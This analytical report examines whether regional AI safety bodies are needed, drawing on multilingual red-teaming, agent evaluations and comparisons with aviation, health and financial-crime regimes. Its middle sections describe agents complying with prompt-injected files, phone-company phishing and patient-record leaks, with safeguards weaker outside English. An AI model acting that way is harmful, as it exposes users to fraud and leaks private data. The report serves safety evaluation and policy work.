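### How a translation can change the verdict

One Malay prompt shows what a local reviewer adds. The English version asked the model to "forge" handwriting, which implies deception, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy". Singapore's team noticed that this more neutral word affected the answer.

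Suppose a model refuses the English request but helps with the Malay one. An automatic comparison would record a weaker safeguard in Malay, even though the Malay prompt only asks about copying handwriting, which could be a calligraphy exercise. A Malay-speaking reviewer would reject that result, replace the verb with one like *memalsukan* ("falsify") and run the test again. If the model still helps, the weakness is real; otherwise, the reviewer has saved the developer from working on a problem that doesn't exist.

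Evaluators sometimes need local knowledge as well as fluency. One Cantonese prompt concerned a poem by T. S. Eliot, and the Canadian team pointed out that his copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a request for the full text was legal there. In Britain, the poem stays in copyright until the end of 2035. The correct verdict depends on where the user lives, which a translator in another country may not think to check.

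Names can also matter. The AI judge gave different verdicts on two nearly identical stories about a man who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The man had a Western name in the English story and an Afghan name in the Farsi one. A reviewer can see this inconsistency by comparing the two versions, but the overall score doesn't show it.

Vij and colleagues suggest adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. This makes a test more realistic but makes its results harder to compare across languages, because the prompts differ. A regional body would probably need a common set of prompts for comparing models and a local set for finding problems.

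### Fraud and data leaks by AI agents

The third exercise tested how models act when they have tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which agents used simulated tools. Some users made openly harmful requests. Others made harmless ones, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. A few requests were harmless but easy to handle carelessly, such as sending a document when two contacts have the same name.

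An agent passed if it refused the harmful requests, ignored the hidden instructions and dealt safely with everything else. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. These figures are much lower than those in the multilingual exercise. However, an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use its tools, so a low score doesn't always mean the agent did something dangerous.

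In Kiswahili, the larger model passed 50.6% of the tasks and the smaller one 19.9%. The smaller model didn't properly refuse any of the 29 openly harmful requests for sensitive information. Kenyan reviewers found that the larger model shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them.

Kenya's team wrote tasks that included a local risk. In one, the agent had to pose as a phone company and trick a customer of M-Pesa, a mobile money service, into visiting a fake page to change a PIN. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu. For the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced M-Pesa with an Indian service. Kenya's knowledge of mobile money fraud was therefore useful in tests for other countries, but only after someone had adapted it.

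Korea's team compared the verdicts on the same tasks in English and Korean. In 50 cases the agent passed in English and failed in Korean, while the reverse happened in nine. Such an uneven split would almost never occur by chance, but different reviewers graded the two languages and may not have been equally strict.

Small differences between languages mean little, because a pass rate of 50% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight points either way, and the main exercise ran each model only once in each language.

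The Farsi results also suggest that agents can look safer than they are. The agents often started a harmful task in Farsi but could not finish it because they used the tools badly. The smaller model did better on sensitive information in Farsi than in English, and Canada's reviewers think this was because it followed malicious instructions less well in Farsi. The reviewers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. A region that tested a model and found it harmless would therefore need to test its successor too.

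The British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office ran a separate part of the exercise on hacking, which compared test settings rather than languages. For example, doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), hardly improved its results, though more capable models might make better use of the extra tokens.

### When people and AI judges disagree

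The Japanese results show the danger of relying on AI judges, which a small regional team would be tempted to do because they are cheap. Human reviewers looked at one model's answers to 400 prompts and found 81 of them unacceptable. The AI judge flagged only 41 of these. Using the AI judge alone would have put the share of acceptable answers at 90%, compared with 80% according to the human reviewers.

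For the other model, the judge missed 19 of 30 unacceptable answers. It never rejected an acceptable answer from either model, so only its rejections were reliable. Across the whole exercise, the most common reason for disagreement was that the judge accepted a harmful answer because it began with a warning.

The judges did worse at assessing agents. One disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one fraud task, the agents did what the criminal wanted in both English and Telugu, but one judge recorded a failure in English and a pass in Telugu.

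The judges were usually too lenient, but both were stricter than the human reviewers in Mandarin, so lowering every score by a fixed amount would make some scores less accurate.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. In some languages, including Farsi and Telugu, only one person reviewed the answers. Korea used four reviewers in the multilingual exercise, and they often disagreed with one another or changed their minds on a second reading. Reviewers in that exercise could also see the AI judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them. For the agent exercise, the organisers kept the AI judge's verdicts off the main grading sheet.

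The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that humans check the work of AI judges. Regional bodies should do this in every language they test, because a judge that works well in French may fail in Telugu.

Paying two reviewers for each of ten languages is affordable, though finding 20 suitable people would probably be harder. If each agent's record takes ten minutes to review, one reviewer would need 52 hours to cover 156 tasks with two models. All 20 reviewers would need 1,040 hours in total, or about six months of full-time work for one person.

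### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

The Network's members mostly translated existing questions, but Singapore also tried a more open approach. In late 2024, its Infocomm Media Development Authority worked with Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit, on a red-teaming exercise in which people from the region looked for failures themselves. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes it as the first multilingual and multicultural exercise of its kind to focus on the Asia-Pacific.

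The challenge covered nine countries and ten languages, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). It focused on cultural bias, using a list of bias types suited to the region. This is a good subject for local testers because a Malaysian, for example, would immediately recognise a stereotype linking an ethnic group to a certain job that may look harmless to someone in London.

Participants got around the safeguards more times in regional languages than in English. The organisers concluded that safeguards are weaker in those languages, which fits the Network's results. But a count of successes is weaker evidence than a success rate, because participants may have made more attempts in their own language.

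The exercise also produced data for new tests, which Singapore's government is developing further. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* recommends the approach to other countries and regions, partly because small companies that build on AI models can rarely afford their own red teaming. In this exercise, a national agency did regional work without a regional body.

### Other studies in Africa and Southeast Asia

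Researchers outside governments have built tests for both regions. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) introduced the first safety test based on the cultures as well as the languages of Southeast Asia. Models struggled with risks that depend on local culture and often failed to distinguish sensitive content from content that was clearly safe or clearly harmful. Filters that block everything above a fixed risk score also performed poorly. A region may need to adjust a filter before using it, even if the filter works well elsewhere.

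*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025) is a similar but smaller study. It introduced a set of red-teaming prompts in Singapore's low-resource languages and found weaknesses in how multilingual models handle toxic content.

African researchers have published more on what models can do than on how safely they behave. AfroBench, from Masakhane, covers 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task, but many of its questions come from English tests. Masakhane's Uhura is closer to a safety test. It contains two English question sets translated into six African languages, and one of the sets tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

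Translation has the same drawback here as in the Network's exercises, because a list of falsehoods that Americans believe may leave out a dangerous health rumour in Nigeria. Kenyan researchers similarly argue that HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, neglects tropical diseases. They proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines but have not yet run it on any models, as Adan and colleagues point out.

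### Do newer models have the same weakness?

Much of the early evidence on low-resource languages came from tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so that evidence is now mainly of historical interest. Uhura tested slightly newer models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, but developers have replaced those too.

The problem remained in July 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that safety training can work less well outside English, particularly in low-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages. The Forum represents leading AI developers, which have little reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own products. But the paper draws partly on the joint tests that Singapore led, so it doesn't show how large the gap is in the best models of late 2026.

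Better language skills could improve or worsen the results. A model that is better at Kiswahili is more likely to detect a fraudulent request, but if it complies, its help will be more useful to the criminal. The only way to find out is to repeat the tests, which would be much cheaper with the existing translations than starting again.

### From a finding to a fix

Few of these studies tracked a failure until it was fixed. Vij and colleagues recommend that developers train and test their models on material originally written in many languages, but they don't report any changes to the two models they tested.

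As a possible remedy, Canada's team in the agent exercise used a small filter model to check prompts before an agent received them. It flagged 99% of the Telugu fraud prompts and all of the Farsi ones. The team did not report how many harmless requests the filter would also block, and a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on the same measure.

In the Barcelona-led study of fetal ultrasound scans, which did not involve language, researchers trained a model on Spanish scans, then adapted it using scans from a few local patients in each African country. On African scans, the adapted model scored above 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The adaptation required local data but not a regional laboratory.

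### Does the tester have to be local?

None of these studies compared a regional body with national institutes or contractors doing the same work. National institutes led the joint exercises, a nonprofit from outside the region helped run Singapore's challenge, and Canada found Telugu speakers within the country.

The best argument for local testers is that they help decide what to test. Adan and colleagues examined three multilingual safety projects with African participants. Only the agent exercise included risks that Africans had defined, and these were in Kenya's fraud tasks. A contractor in London could hire a Kiswahili speaker to translate a fraud test but might never think of including M-Pesa, a mobile payment service. But Kenya's team defined these risks as a national member, and a contractor could have asked the team for advice.

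Comparing a regional team, a national institute and a contractor directly would not be difficult. A funder could give each the same budget and a month to test the same two models. Independent reviewers who did not know which team had sent each report could count the serious failures. Three months later, the funder could check how many the developers had fixed. Kiswahili would be a sensible language to start with, because the Network has already translated 156 tasks into it.

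## What surveys and counts show about national capacity and representation

The most quoted figure on how many countries have their own AI testers comes from Segun and colleagues, who write that only 26.8% of "states measured" showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The figure covers only Africa, is several years old and is weak evidence about who can test a model. Other counts are also flawed, but they leave little doubt that institutes and seats are concentrated in rich countries.

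### The 26.8% figure

The first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI covered 138 countries, 41 of them in Africa. Of those 41, 11 (26.8%) showed relevant activity. Research ICT Africa repeats the percentage without saying that it is a share of the 41 African countries, so a reader could easily mistake it for a worldwide figure.

Researchers counted a country as active if they found evidence in at least one of three categories: government frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state actors. A country could therefore qualify through a university project even if its government had done nothing. Kenya was the only African country with evidence in all three categories. Its framework was a passage in the national Digital Masterplan calling for a future AI strategy that would ensure safety. A government can publish such a passage without employing anyone to test AI systems.

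ICTworks reports that 38 countries worldwide (28%) had taken steps on safety, accuracy and reliability. The two figures may not be comparable, but if they use the same definition, Africa was barely below the world average, and most rich countries had taken no such steps either. However, Segun and colleagues report that Africa had the lowest average score of any region on this topic.

The evidence dates from November 2021 to November 2023, according to LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024). Britain announced the first AI safety institute just as that period ended, and the African Union's strategy followed in 2024, so the figure doesn't reflect the institutes or the strategy.

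### The 2026 edition

A second edition, published in July 2026, uses evidence up to September 2025. It covers 135 countries, 39 of them African, according to African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026). Africa's average score was 22 out of 100, compared with about 35 worldwide, and only six African countries scored above the world average. The headline results do not include an updated 26.8% figure.

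The scores are a poor guide to which countries can test AI, because the index measures laws, policies, civil society and other conditions linked to human rights. A country can do well on all of these without having anyone who can run an evaluation. Nigeria (45.9) scored slightly higher than Singapore (45.2), although Singapore's institute ran the models in the Network's multilingual exercise. The Kyrgyz Republic came second in Asia, and Brazil scored ten points more than the United States.

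Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, notes that low scores often reflect an early stage of AI use or limited institutional capacity. They do not necessarily mean that a government is ignoring the problem.

The Global Center on AI Governance, which produces the index, co-founded the African Hub, and its staff helped write the plan for an African safety institute. It therefore has an interest in showing that Africa lacks capacity. But it hired a local expert in each country to collect the evidence, which is more than most index producers do.

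### Countries with an institute

Stanford HAI lists five countries with fully operational AI safety institutes: Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel. India and France have launched theirs, and Canada, South Korea, Germany and Brazil are developing them. The list relies on a 2025 catalogue, All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, which defines an institute as a specialised, state-backed body.

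Parts of the list are out of date or doubtful. Canada's and South Korea's institutes have already reviewed results in the Network's joint tests, and Malaysia announced an institute in July 2026. Stanford HAI also names Current AI as France's institute, whereas CFG described the evaluation centre run by Inria and the national measurement laboratory.

With Malaysia included, 12 countries have an institute open or planned, which leaves 181 of the UN's 193 members without one. Even if ten institutes were missing from the catalogue, more than 170 countries would have none.

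### Countries outside the main AI initiatives

By Stanford HAI's count, only Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan endorsed every major international AI initiative between 2019 and 2025. The number of countries left out depends on which initiatives one includes. The 2025 Paris summit statement had 64 signatories, including the African Union Commission and the EU, so at most 62 were countries and at least 131 UN members did not sign.

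Those 131 include the United States and Britain, which refused to sign, so a missing signature does not show a lack of capacity. Some countries never had the choice to sign, as with the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which were open only to its members and a few partners.

Selecting the countries that have assessed their readiness for AI with help from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, would reverse the pattern. These countries are concentrated in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and parts of South and Southeast Asia, and most major AI-producing countries have not taken part.

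### Seats by region

The table takes the Network's ten members from the NIST and UK AISI lists, groups them by region, and adds any AI safety body that serves the whole region. "None known" means that Stanford HAI's overview of safety institutes lists no such body.

| Region | Network members | Regional AI safety body |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | The EU, France, Britain | EU AI Office |
| North America | Canada, the United States | None known |
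| East Asia | Japan, South Korea | None known |
| Southeast Asia | Singapore | ASEAN AI SAFE, adopted but apparently not yet open |
| Africa | Kenya | The African Hub does research; others have proposed continental bodies |
| Australia and New Zealand | Australia | None known |
| Pacific islands | None | None known |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None | None known |
| Arab states | None | None known |
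| South Asia | None | None known |

Counting members understates how many countries have some representation, because the EU's seat represents 27 countries. Together with the eight members outside the EU, that brings the Network's total to 35 countries, or 18% of the UN's membership. Without the EU's seat, the total would be nine. If ASEAN and the African Union each had a seat like the EU's, it would rise to 98 UN members, just over half. But a shared seat may give a small country very little say, as the EU's arrangements show.

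The 40 members of the UN scientific panel are harder to count by region because they serve as individuals. A Peruvian professor in Boston could count as Latin American by nationality or North American by employer, and would not represent Peru in either case. Even if all 40 came from different countries, 153 UN member states would have no national on the panel.

### Regions without a safety body

Latin America probably has the most to build on. Brazil is developing an institute, and Brazil and Chile are among the top 15 countries in the 2026 index. Researchers in the region also have experience assessing AI that governments already use. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, a laboratory at Chile's Adolfo Ibáñez University has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models since 2021. A team at the University of Buenos Aires audited a system that predicts teenage pregnancies in the Argentine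 province of Salta and found that its training data was contaminated.

Such a team could help governments that share its language. The Caribbean would gain less from tests in Spanish, since many of its countries use English, French or Dutch. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no published audit of a system in use there.

The Arab states have a reason to share tests of AI models, because Arabic is an official language in all of them. Stanford University and the company Arabic.ai have built an Arabic test, HELM Arabic, which covers school subjects, grammar and safety questions specific to the region. Arabic.ai's model came first, with 0.86 out of 1, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.82) and GPT-5.1 (0.81). Arabic.ai has a conflict of interest because it helped build the test, which would be a good reason for a regional body to run the next version.

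A test in standard Arabic could miss failures in Moroccan or Iraqi dialects. Stanford HAI reports such a gap in Slovenia, where Mistral Medium 3.1 answered 90% of reasoning questions correctly in standard Slovenian and 53% in a local dialect. That model is now old, but a regional body could run the same comparison on new ones. Israel has an institute, though politics make it an unlikely partner for most of its neighbours.

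In South Asia, India is the natural candidate for a hub. A research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras leads the Indic LLM Arena, where the public compares models in more than 20 Indian languages on language quality, cultural knowledge and safety. Some of this work would be useful abroad, because Bengali is the main language of Bangladesh and millions of Sri Lankans speak Tamil. Another group, LibTech India, has analysed tens of millions of wage payments made through the national identity system, breaking down delays and rejections by caste.

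India's institute has no known mandate from its neighbours. When Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued for an Indian institute in 2024, their reasons were all national, including lighter regulation and easier access to foreign markets. India is not in the Network, so it could not tell its neighbours what members discuss in closed meetings. Rivalry between India and Pakistan has long paralysed South Asia's main regional organisation. India could more realistically begin by publishing its Bengali and Tamil tests, which Bangladesh and Sri Lanka could use without joining any group.

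The data barely cover the Pacific islands. In Oceania, the 2026 index ranks only Australia and New Zealand. Australia could share the Network's guidance with the islands, and a regional adviser of the kind Dornan recommended would suit their small populations better than a full testing laboratory.

Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* describes the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which brings together research institutions from Asia, Africa and Latin America to evaluate AI in real use. One speaker gave the example of a model that translated a local expression for "waters have broken" as "thrown away water". A clinic's chatbot that made this mistake could fail to recognise that a woman was in labour. Like the African Hub, the network consists of researchers, not governments.

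### Public views of AI in Southeast Asia

Public concern about AI could be another reason to create regional bodies, but the best regional data are old. *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia* (Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Cambridge, uses a Gallup poll of 125,000 people in 121 countries and consultations in mid-2025 with 23 people from industry, universities and government.

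In Southeast Asia, 33% of respondents thought AI would mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years, and 27% thought it would mostly harm them. Worldwide, 39% expected it to help. Respondents in Vietnam, Thailand and Singapore were the most optimistic in the region, with around 50% expecting AI to help. In Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia, more people expected harm than help. Women were less optimistic than men, especially in Cambodia, where the gap was 17 percentage points.

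Gallup conducted the poll in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and asked about "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own". Many respondents had probably never used anything like a modern chatbot. In a 2025 Ipsos survey cited by Roupakia and colleagues, about 80% of Indonesians and Thais agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. The questions differ too much to measure how opinion changed, but the 2021 poll doesn't justify calling Indonesians pessimistic today.

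The brief recommends shared auditing tools and cross-border evaluation of models in ASEAN. These are good ideas, but the poll does not directly support them because Gallup did not ask who should test AI. In the region, 43% of respondents strongly feared that criminals would steal their data, and people with that fear might prefer a stronger national regulator.

Newer research mainly covers schools and universities. Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026) reports that almost 90% of students in Vietnam use generative AI, but only about a quarter have had formal training. The ASEAN Foundation, which published the research with support from Google's charitable arm, concludes that AI use is growing faster than institutions can guide it. These findings support training teachers, but they don't show whether health ministries or banks can test the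 systems they buy.

### Frontier models and systems already in use

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the new institutes would leave a large gap even if every country had one, because they study what frontier models might do in future while nobody checks the systems that already decide who gets welfare or medical care. Rich countries have other forms of scrutiny. Britain, for example, had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024.

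Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector. Across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of systems in use over ten years. The total number of audits must be higher, because some are not published. Their own organisation, Eticas, has not released two of the three audits it carried out in Latin America. Eticas also has an interest in the finding, since it would benefit from more demand for audits. Still, the count would have to be many times too low to change the conclusion that few systems are independently audited.

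The child-welfare system that Eticas audited shows what a frontier test would miss. It predicted which children the state would separate from their families, which happened to about three in 1,000. Its headline score was 0.94 out of 1, but at the risk level that triggered an alert, it identified only 73% of the children who were separated. If these rates applied to all 3.9 million children in the data, about 11,700 would be separated, and the system would miss roughly 3,200 of them. It would flag 195,000 children, the top 5%, to find the other 8,500.

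The institutes' mandates mostly support the argument. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the British institute's subject as advanced AI, and AISI's cyber range has nothing to do with welfare payments. However, Galdon Clavell and Magaard go too far when they claim that none of these bodies monitors AI after its release:

- The EU AI Office receives reports of serious incidents and complaints about models on the market, though it deals mainly with general-purpose models.
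- Singapore's institute works on the safe deployment of models as well as their design, according to Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*.

Two factual errors also weaken the paper's case against the Network. It counts eleven members instead of ten, perhaps because ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul statement. It also treats the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review of the risks of general-purpose AI, as the Network's first report, and so cites the review's focus on frontier models as evidence of the Network's priorities. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the review in November 2023, a year before the Network existed. More than 100 independent experts wrote the 2026 edition, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

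The Network's joint tests covered mobile money fraud and leaks of patient records, so its work is closer to everyday risks than the paper suggests. But members tested models with simulated tools and did not examine a bank's or hospital's actual system, so the main criticism still applies.

This is partly an opportunity for a new regional body, which could leave most frontier testing to the existing institutes and begin with systems its governments already use. Testing those systems would need less computing power but more legal access.

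### Measuring the effect of a regional body

These counts show what countries lack, but not whether a regional body would fix the shortage. A country without testers could get them from a regional laboratory, a national institute, a foreign partner or a private auditor. Comparing Europe with other regions does not answer the question either. European countries hold the top ten places in the 2026 index, but they were rich and had strong regulators before the AI Office opened, and Norway, which ranked first, is not in the EU.

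Incident counts are even harder to interpret. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Stanford HAI notes that the database's coverage leans towards English-language media. If a regional office in Southeast Asia started collecting reports in Thai and Khmer, the region's total would rise, which could be mistaken for an increase in harm.

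The 2026 index could serve as a baseline, because its evidence ends on 30 September 2025, two days after the African Hub's launch and less than a month before ASEAN's leaders adopted AI SAFE. A later edition could show whether Africa and Southeast Asia improved faster than Latin America or South Asia. But the average number of responsible AI topics that Global South countries cover in their policies already rose from 2.5 to 4.7 between the first two editions, with almost no help from regional safety bodies. A further rise would be weak evidence that those bodies had helped unless researchers also recorded which governments had asked one for help, what they received and whether they then tested or fixed a system.

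## What regional bodies do in aviation, health, financial crime and measurement

Regional bodies in older fields have a track record, which the AI safety bodies in Southeast Asia and Africa almost entirely lack. In aviation, small countries share safety inspectors. In health, national offices send warnings to the World Health Organization (WHO), often through its regional offices. Regional anti-money-laundering bodies review their members' laws, and regional measurement organisations check that a degree or a kilogram is the same in every member's laboratory.

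### Aviation: shared inspectors

The Chicago Convention of 1944 makes each country responsible for the safety of its own airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes the standards and audits how well countries apply them. A country with three airliners still needs people who can assess pilots, maintenance and airports, though it may not have full-time work for any of them.

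A regional safety oversight organisation lets several countries share inspectors. The members first agree on common rules based on ICAO's standards. When a country needs an inspector, the regional body sends one to examine an airline's aircraft and records, then report to the national authority. In most regions, that authority still decides whether the airline may fly.

ICAO's *Basic Information about RSOOs and Other Mechanisms* (2025) lists 15 regional bodies and similar arrangements, whose work falls into three levels: giving advice, helping with inspections, and issuing certificates or rules. Most bodies give only advice, or advice and some help with inspections. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does all three for 31 countries, which have transferred some of their tasks to the EU, as EASA's *Regional Safety Oversight Organisations (RSOOs)* explains.

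Africa has six of these bodies, and their main problem is a lack of money. *Follow-up Study for the Development and Implementation of a Strategic Plan* (Konzali, Foillard and Zizi, 2025) evaluated them for an EU-funded project, using interviews and earlier studies. Many member states do not pay their agreed contributions, so some bodies cannot pay staff or plan their work. The southern African body serves 16 countries but has only one expert for most of the subjects it covers, so work on those subjects stops if the expert leaves.

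Some governments also use their regional body for free training but do not put the common rules into national law. Inspectors then have to learn different rules for each country, which removes much of the benefit of sharing inspectors.

Regional bodies also overlap in membership. ICAO's list shows that all 17 members of one African aviation body, AAMAC, belong to at least one other, and Comoros belongs to three. AAMAC and two neighbouring bodies dealt with this by agreeing that AAMAC would cover only air navigation. The African Union and Smart Africa could divide AI work in the same way.

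Konzali and colleagues advise these bodies to settle their funding and duties before they consider merging. One option is a small charge on air passengers, which two of the bodies were preparing to introduce. If a body cost $3 million a year and its region had ten million passengers, each passenger would pay 30 cents. For an AI safety body, a 1% levy on $300 million of government AI contracts would raise the same amount.

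African countries' average safety results have improved over the past decade. The regional bodies probably helped, but so did several other programmes, and the evaluation does not separate their effects.

The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO), which has ten member states, took a long time to work well. It opened in 2007 with help from the Asian Development Bank (ADB). ADB's own evaluation, *Establishment of the Pacific Aviation Safety Office Project (Pacific Region)*, concluded that pooling technical services was a sound idea for small states, but that PASO's early management was weak and some members wanted clearer accounts.

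The World Bank then paid for an eight-year reform, which included a pool of regional inspectors. The World Bank's *Pacific Aviation Safety Office Reform Project Additional Financing II* (2018) budgets a further $3.85 million for it, or $385,000 per member. When the reform ended, PASO (2022) described itself as having become a "high functioning and truly regional organisation". Even if this self-assessment is right, PASO needed 15 years and a great deal of outside money to get there.

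Dornan recommends that regional bodies in the Pacific advise national bodies and leave them to provide services. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) is a partial exception. The Asian Development Bank saw an advantage in using PASO rather than hiring another country's inspectors, because PASO's members also get regular professional advice and administrative support.

The comparison with AI is weakest on enforcement. National authorities license airlines and can ground their aircraft. Most countries do not require chatbot developers to have a licence, and a developer's computers may be on another continent. Inspectors also have detailed international standards for checking aircraft engines, but there are often no such standards for testing chatbots.

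### Health: fast warnings and slow approvals

The International Health Regulations are the nearest existing equivalent to a relay for AI incidents. They legally require almost every country to have a national focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any time. A warning should travel as follows:

1. A hospital or local health office notices an unusual illness and tells the health ministry.
2. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.
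3. If at least two answers are yes, the focal point notifies WHO within 24 hours, normally through a contact point at one of its six regional offices.
4. WHO can ask for more details. It can also start with a report from another source and ask the government to confirm it.
5. If the danger is great enough, WHO's director-general declares an international emergency.

The four questions are useful because an official can answer them before knowing exactly what the illness is. A regional AI office could write a similar list for incidents, with questions such as whether people in other countries use the same model.

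In practice, the focal points often struggle to act quickly. At WHO's request, Wilson, Halabi and colleagues interviewed 25 people and surveyed 105 for *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2021). They found that focal points had trouble getting approval and information from other ministries. If three ministries must approve a report in turn and each takes two days, a warning that should take 24 hours takes six days.

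The Ebola epidemic in West Africa shows how harmful delay can be. It began in Guinea in December 2013, but nobody identified the virus until a laboratory in Lyon tested samples in March 2014. WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August. A later review found weaknesses in the focal points, but these cannot explain the whole delay, because WHO had known about the outbreak for more than four months before it declared the emergency.

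Countries also responded slowly to COVID-19 after WHO had warned them. The World Federation of Public Health Associations' *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* summarises an official review of what went wrong. The reviewers wanted governments to follow the existing rules more consistently and to have regular contact with WHO between emergencies. They did not think extra alert levels would have helped.

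Regional bodies can keep up regular contact by simple means. WHO's Western Pacific office, for example, has used a practice exercise to test its region's focal points since 2008, and a similar exercise would suit AI contact points.

Laboratories are a more encouraging example. In early February 2020, Senegal and South Africa were the only African countries with laboratories that could test for the new coronavirus. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), an African Union agency with five regional centres, worked with WHO to train other countries' laboratory staff and supply test kits. Within about three months, more than 40 African countries could test for the virus.

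Africa CDC was only partly responsible for the spread of testing, since many of these countries already had suitable machines and staff from work on influenza and HIV. Testing also spread more easily because the same chemical test works in every country, unlike a test of a chatbot's medical advice.

A health ministry can investigate an outbreak by taking its own samples from patients, but the records that explain an AI failure often belong to a foreign company. A duty on governments alone would therefore miss much of the evidence. However, unless people have already downloaded a faulty model, its developer can change or withdraw it everywhere within hours, which nobody can do with a virus.

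### Financial crime: reviews against other countries' standards

The G7 group of rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF has 40 members (Shankar, *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*). Together with nine regional bodies, it covers more than 200 jurisdictions (*Global Network*, from the Caribbean body, CFATF), so roughly 160 take part only through a regional body.

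FATF writes the standards on financial crime, and its regional bodies help check whether countries meet them. To review a country, a regional body sends experts from other member countries to examine the country's laws and find out whether police, courts and banks apply them. The members then discuss the experts' report and adopt a final version. The country has to report on its progress. If the problems are serious, FATF may put the country on a public "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a "black list".

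The lists put pressure on countries to act on the reviews, because foreign banks become more careful about dealing with a listed country. *Regulatory impact assessment*, a journal editorial, describes the standards as formally non-binding rules that countries "ignore at their peril". This pressure has helped to spread similar laws around the world, but the editorial says FATF gave little thought at first to whether they would reduce crime or have harmful side effects. FATF's first recommendations came from the experience and wish lists of a small group of experts.

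Poorer countries have had limited influence on FATF's standards, although their regional bodies can attend its plenary meetings and join working groups. *The participation of low and middle-income countries in the Financial Action Task*, a paper from the Norwegian anti-corruption research centre U4, cites literature arguing that richer countries still drive the agenda. U4 also found it unclear how FATF chooses each working group's members. ASEAN or the African Union could likewise have a seat in the AI Network but little influence over its agenda.

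FATF has also faced accusations of treating its own members more gently. *It’s Time to Reform and Refocus the Financial Action Task Force*, from the London think tank RUSI, points out that FATF had readily listed members of its regional bodies in that round of reviews. It had listed none of its own members until it added Iceland in 2019. Richer countries may simply have had better controls, though large laundering scandals in some of them make this less convincing. FATF has since listed two larger members, Türkiye and South Africa.

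Shankar thinks AI needs similar regional organisations that could turn global standards into local guidance, because the risks in Southeast Asia may differ from those in the United States or the Middle East. FATF's regional bodies already do something like this. The Eurasian Group's *FATF-style regional bodies* describes how they study the most common laundering schemes in their regions and tell banks, police and regulators about them. An AI office could study scripts from scam centres and share its findings in the same way, without reviewing or punishing anyone.

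A grey list for AI would be much harder to justify. Shankar suggests that it might be possible to limit a listed country's access to advanced models or cloud computing, but only if the G7 first agreed on much more AI policy. Listing a country could also harm its residents without making the models safer. For example, if a model gave dangerous advice in Chichewa, a review of Malawi might conclude that its government lacked testers. Malawi's clinics could then lose access to the models, while the developer's safeguards stayed the same.

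### Measurement: the closest parallel

When a Kenyan laboratory certifies a thermometer, a buyer in Germany needs to know the certificate is reliable. Since 1999, national measurement institutes have had an arrangement for recognising one another's certificates. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) coordinates it with six regional organisations.

The arrangement certifies what laboratories can do. An institute might claim, for example, that it can calibrate a certain thermometer at 420°C to within a thousandth of a degree. Its claim goes through these steps:

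1. A few leading institutes from each region measure the same object or quantity. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016), a review for the committee that supervises the arrangement, recommends no more than three per region where an object has to travel from one to the next.
2. Some of them also take part in a regional comparison, which is open to the region's other institutes. This links the regional results to the global ones, as AIST's *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, from a Japanese research institute, explains.
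3. The institute submits its claim, and experts in its own region check the evidence and the laboratory's procedures.
4. The other regions have three weeks to say whether they will review the claim. Any region that reviews it can ask for changes.
5. BIPM publishes the claim in a public database once the reviewing regions have accepted it.

Suppose institute A measures 0.2 units above the reference value in a global comparison, and institute B measures 0.5 units above A in a later regional one. Adding the two differences puts B about 0.7 units above the global reference, although B never took part in the global comparison. The uncertainties also add up, so B's result is less certain than A's.

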